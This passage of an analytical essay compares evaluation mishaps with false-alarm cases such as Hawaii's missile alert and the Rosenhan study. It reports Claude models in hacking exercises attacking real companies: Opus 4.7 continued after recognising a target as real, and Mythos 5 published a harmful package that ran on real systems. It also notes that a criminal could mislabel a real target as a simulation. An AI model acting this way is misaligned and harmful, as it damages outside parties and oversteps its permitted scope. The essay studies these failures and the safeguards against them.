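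The earliest of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional company in its scenario happened to share its name with a real website, and when Opus had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company instead. Its reasoning shows that in all four runs it eventually recognised the company's systems as real. It continued anyway, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data.

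Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful software package on a public site, and reasoned beforehand that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because the computers showed a date in 2026 and it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although these organisations were genuine. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. When automatic scanners began installing it, the model assumed that they were part of the simulation too.

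The newest model, which Anthropic was using only for internal research, broke into one company's application while assuming that everything it reached was part of the exercise. Later in the run, it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to. Anthropic says that even this model should have stopped sooner.

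The newest model's record consists of one run, and the three models faced different scenarios, so we can't conclude that newer models are better at noticing when a target is real. Anthropic says that the pattern fits such an improvement but that it would need more tests to be confident. The rate of six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) also doesn't measure how often Claude ignores signs that a target is real. To measure that, we would need to know how many runs came across a real system and in how many of those Claude left it alone.

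None of these was a blind test, because Anthropic had told the models that they were in an exercise. The models correctly believed this but wrongly inferred that their actions could not affect anyone outside the exercise. A model can therefore know that it is being tested and still do real damage if the tester's description of the environment is false.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been given false information. This argument is a better defence of the newest model than of Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic says Opus continued because it assumed the systems were part of the challenge, but reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

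The incidents also show why it is dangerous for a model to avoid harm only when it believes that its targets are real. A criminal could get such a model to attack a real company by describing the company as a simulation. The public versions of Claude have further safeguards that Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks, but it had switched them off for these tests.

### Hospital staff who expected impostors

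People can also become suspicious of real cases when there are no tests. In 1973, the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that he had sent eight healthy people, posing as patients, to 12 psychiatric hospitals. Staff admitted them every time and never discovered the deception, according to Simply Psychology's *Rosenhan Experiment*. In a follow-up, a hospital was warned to expect more impostors. Its staff judged that 41 of 193 patients (21%) were probably fake, although Rosenhan had sent nobody.

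Later investigations have cast doubt on Rosenhan's work. Simply Psychology reports that the journalist Susannah Cahalan could confirm the identities of only two of the eight impostors. In *Rosenhan revisited*, Scull (2023) calls the study a successful scientific fraud, while the blog post *Pro-psychiatry and psychiatric diagnosis* (2024) says only that Rosenhan at least exaggerated. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer had already attacked the study's design in *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer, 1976), arguing that the study proved little except that psychiatrists don't detect people who fake symptoms.

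These criticisms mainly concern the impostors, but the figure of 41 in 193 comes from the same researcher, so it is best treated as an illustration. Even if the figure is accurate, determining how much of the suspicion the warning caused would require a comparison with staff who were not warned.

### How likely a suspicious case is to be a test

How suspicious someone should be depends on how common tests are as well as on the clues in the case. Let s be the share of cases that are tests. Let L be the number of times more common a clue is in tests than in real cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

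probability of a test = sL / (sL + 1 − s)

Suppose a laboratory handles 1,000 cases, 3% of them tests, and suspiciously neat handwriting appears in half the tests and 5% of the real cases. L is 10. The clue appears in 15 of the 30 tests and about 49 of the 970 real cases, so a case with neat handwriting has only a 24% chance of being a test. If half of all cases were tests, the same clue would appear in 250 tests and 25 real cases, and the chance would be 91%.

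A clue can also point the other way. If it is ten times as common in real cases as in tests, L is 0.1.

| Share of cases that are tests | Chance of a test after a clue that favours "test" (L = 10) | Chance of a test after a clue that favours "real" (L = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 91% |

Keeping tests rare therefore helps to disguise them, because after one slip by the tester, the case is still more likely to be real than a test. But several slips can reveal the test. Two independent clues with an L of 10 each have a combined L of 100, which raises the chance that the case is a test from 3% to 76%.

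When tests are rare, most suspicions can be wrong even if the person or system is good at recognising tests. In the study of replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests. At that rate, if 3% of its cases were tests and it recognised all of them, it would correctly suspect 30 cases in every 1,000 and wrongly suspect 52.

The bottom row of the table describes someone whose cases are almost all tests. Even after a clue that strongly suggests a real case, the chance of a test is 91%, so careful reasoning alone would often lead them to dismiss a real event. Airport screeners are in a similar position with weapons, and may relax once the software indicates that it didn't add one. An AI model may also be in this position if it is asked to break into computers almost only during tests, as with the AI Security Institute's sabotage scenarios.

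A model can also misjudge a clue. Mythos 5 treated a 2026 date as evidence of a simulation, but real computers also show 2026 dates in 2026. If a clue is equally common in tests and real cases, L is 1 and the probability should not change. The model may have made this mistake because its training data came from earlier years.

The Hawaiian officer made the opposite error, despite a history that suggested a drill. Civil Beat reports that the agency had already run 26 internal missile drills and that he remembered taking part in about five. Hearing "this is not a drill" could outweigh that history only if drills never used the phrase. The January 2018 drill did use it, so a Hawaiian officer who heard it afterwards would have had less reason to believe it.

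Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told a House subcommittee that the false alert could make the public less likely to trust a real one.

The right action depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on how likely the case is to be a test. A model that attacks a target it is 91% sure is simulated has, by its own estimate, a 9% chance of attacking a real company. If attacking a real company would be 1,000 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, the model should stop whenever the chance that the target is real exceeds about 0.1%.

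### Keeping tests and real events apart

The simplest safeguard is an agreed phrase that marks every message in an exercise. Hawaii's annual hurricane exercise uses "exercise, exercise, exercise" and ends if a real emergency occurs. Participants also need a stop word that halts the exercise at once and is never part of the scenario. Otherwise, someone who is really injured may seem to be acting.

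The FCC's final report advises agencies to say "This is a test" in test messages and to avoid "This is Not a Drill" and "Real World". The report says "This is Not a Drill" has a "regrettable resonance" in Hawaii, where it was part of the 1941 warning about the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*. The report also recommends separating test software from live software and making the confirmation prompt specific, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). Wiley describes other agencies' systems that use watermarks and colours to distinguish test from live.

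All these labels make accidents less likely, but they also tell the officer that the case is a test. An agency that uses them can find out whether officers know the procedure, but not how they would behave if they thought a missile was coming. To study that, it has to hide the fact that it is running a drill and control what the officer's actions can set off. In Hawaii, the agency made the call realistic, but the officer could still alert the public on his own.

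Requiring a second person's approval provides some of that control without revealing the drill. Hawaii now requires two officers to approve every test and every real alert. McGinnis says this would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer was mistaken. The rule would help less if both officers heard the same misleading message, so it would be safer if the second officer knew about the drill.

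One possible safeguard for AI models is an instruction to treat every case as real. The model then doesn't have to guess, and the tester doesn't have to persuade it that a scenario is genuine. But taken literally, the instruction would defeat a test of hacking skill, because a model should refuse to attack targets it treats as real companies. The tester could instead list the machines the model may attack and tell it to treat everything else as real. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

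A prompt does not help if the model ignores it, as Opus 4.7 might have done. Anthropic therefore also plans to monitor tests continuously and do more to check its suppliers' work. It says that testing every possible route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. These measures work whether or not the model believes what it has been told.

Treating every case as real would not have helped in Hawaii, since that is what the officer did. Wrongly ignoring a missile warning could lead to many deaths, which is far worse than the wasted test run when a model wrongly stops an exercise. The officer needed a way to check with Pacific Command that the call was genuine. Ralph Cossa, who led a research institute in Honolulu, told the Associated Press that he hoped the agency would have such a procedure in future. The officer said he was trained to send the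 alert as fast as possible, so the check would have to be quick.
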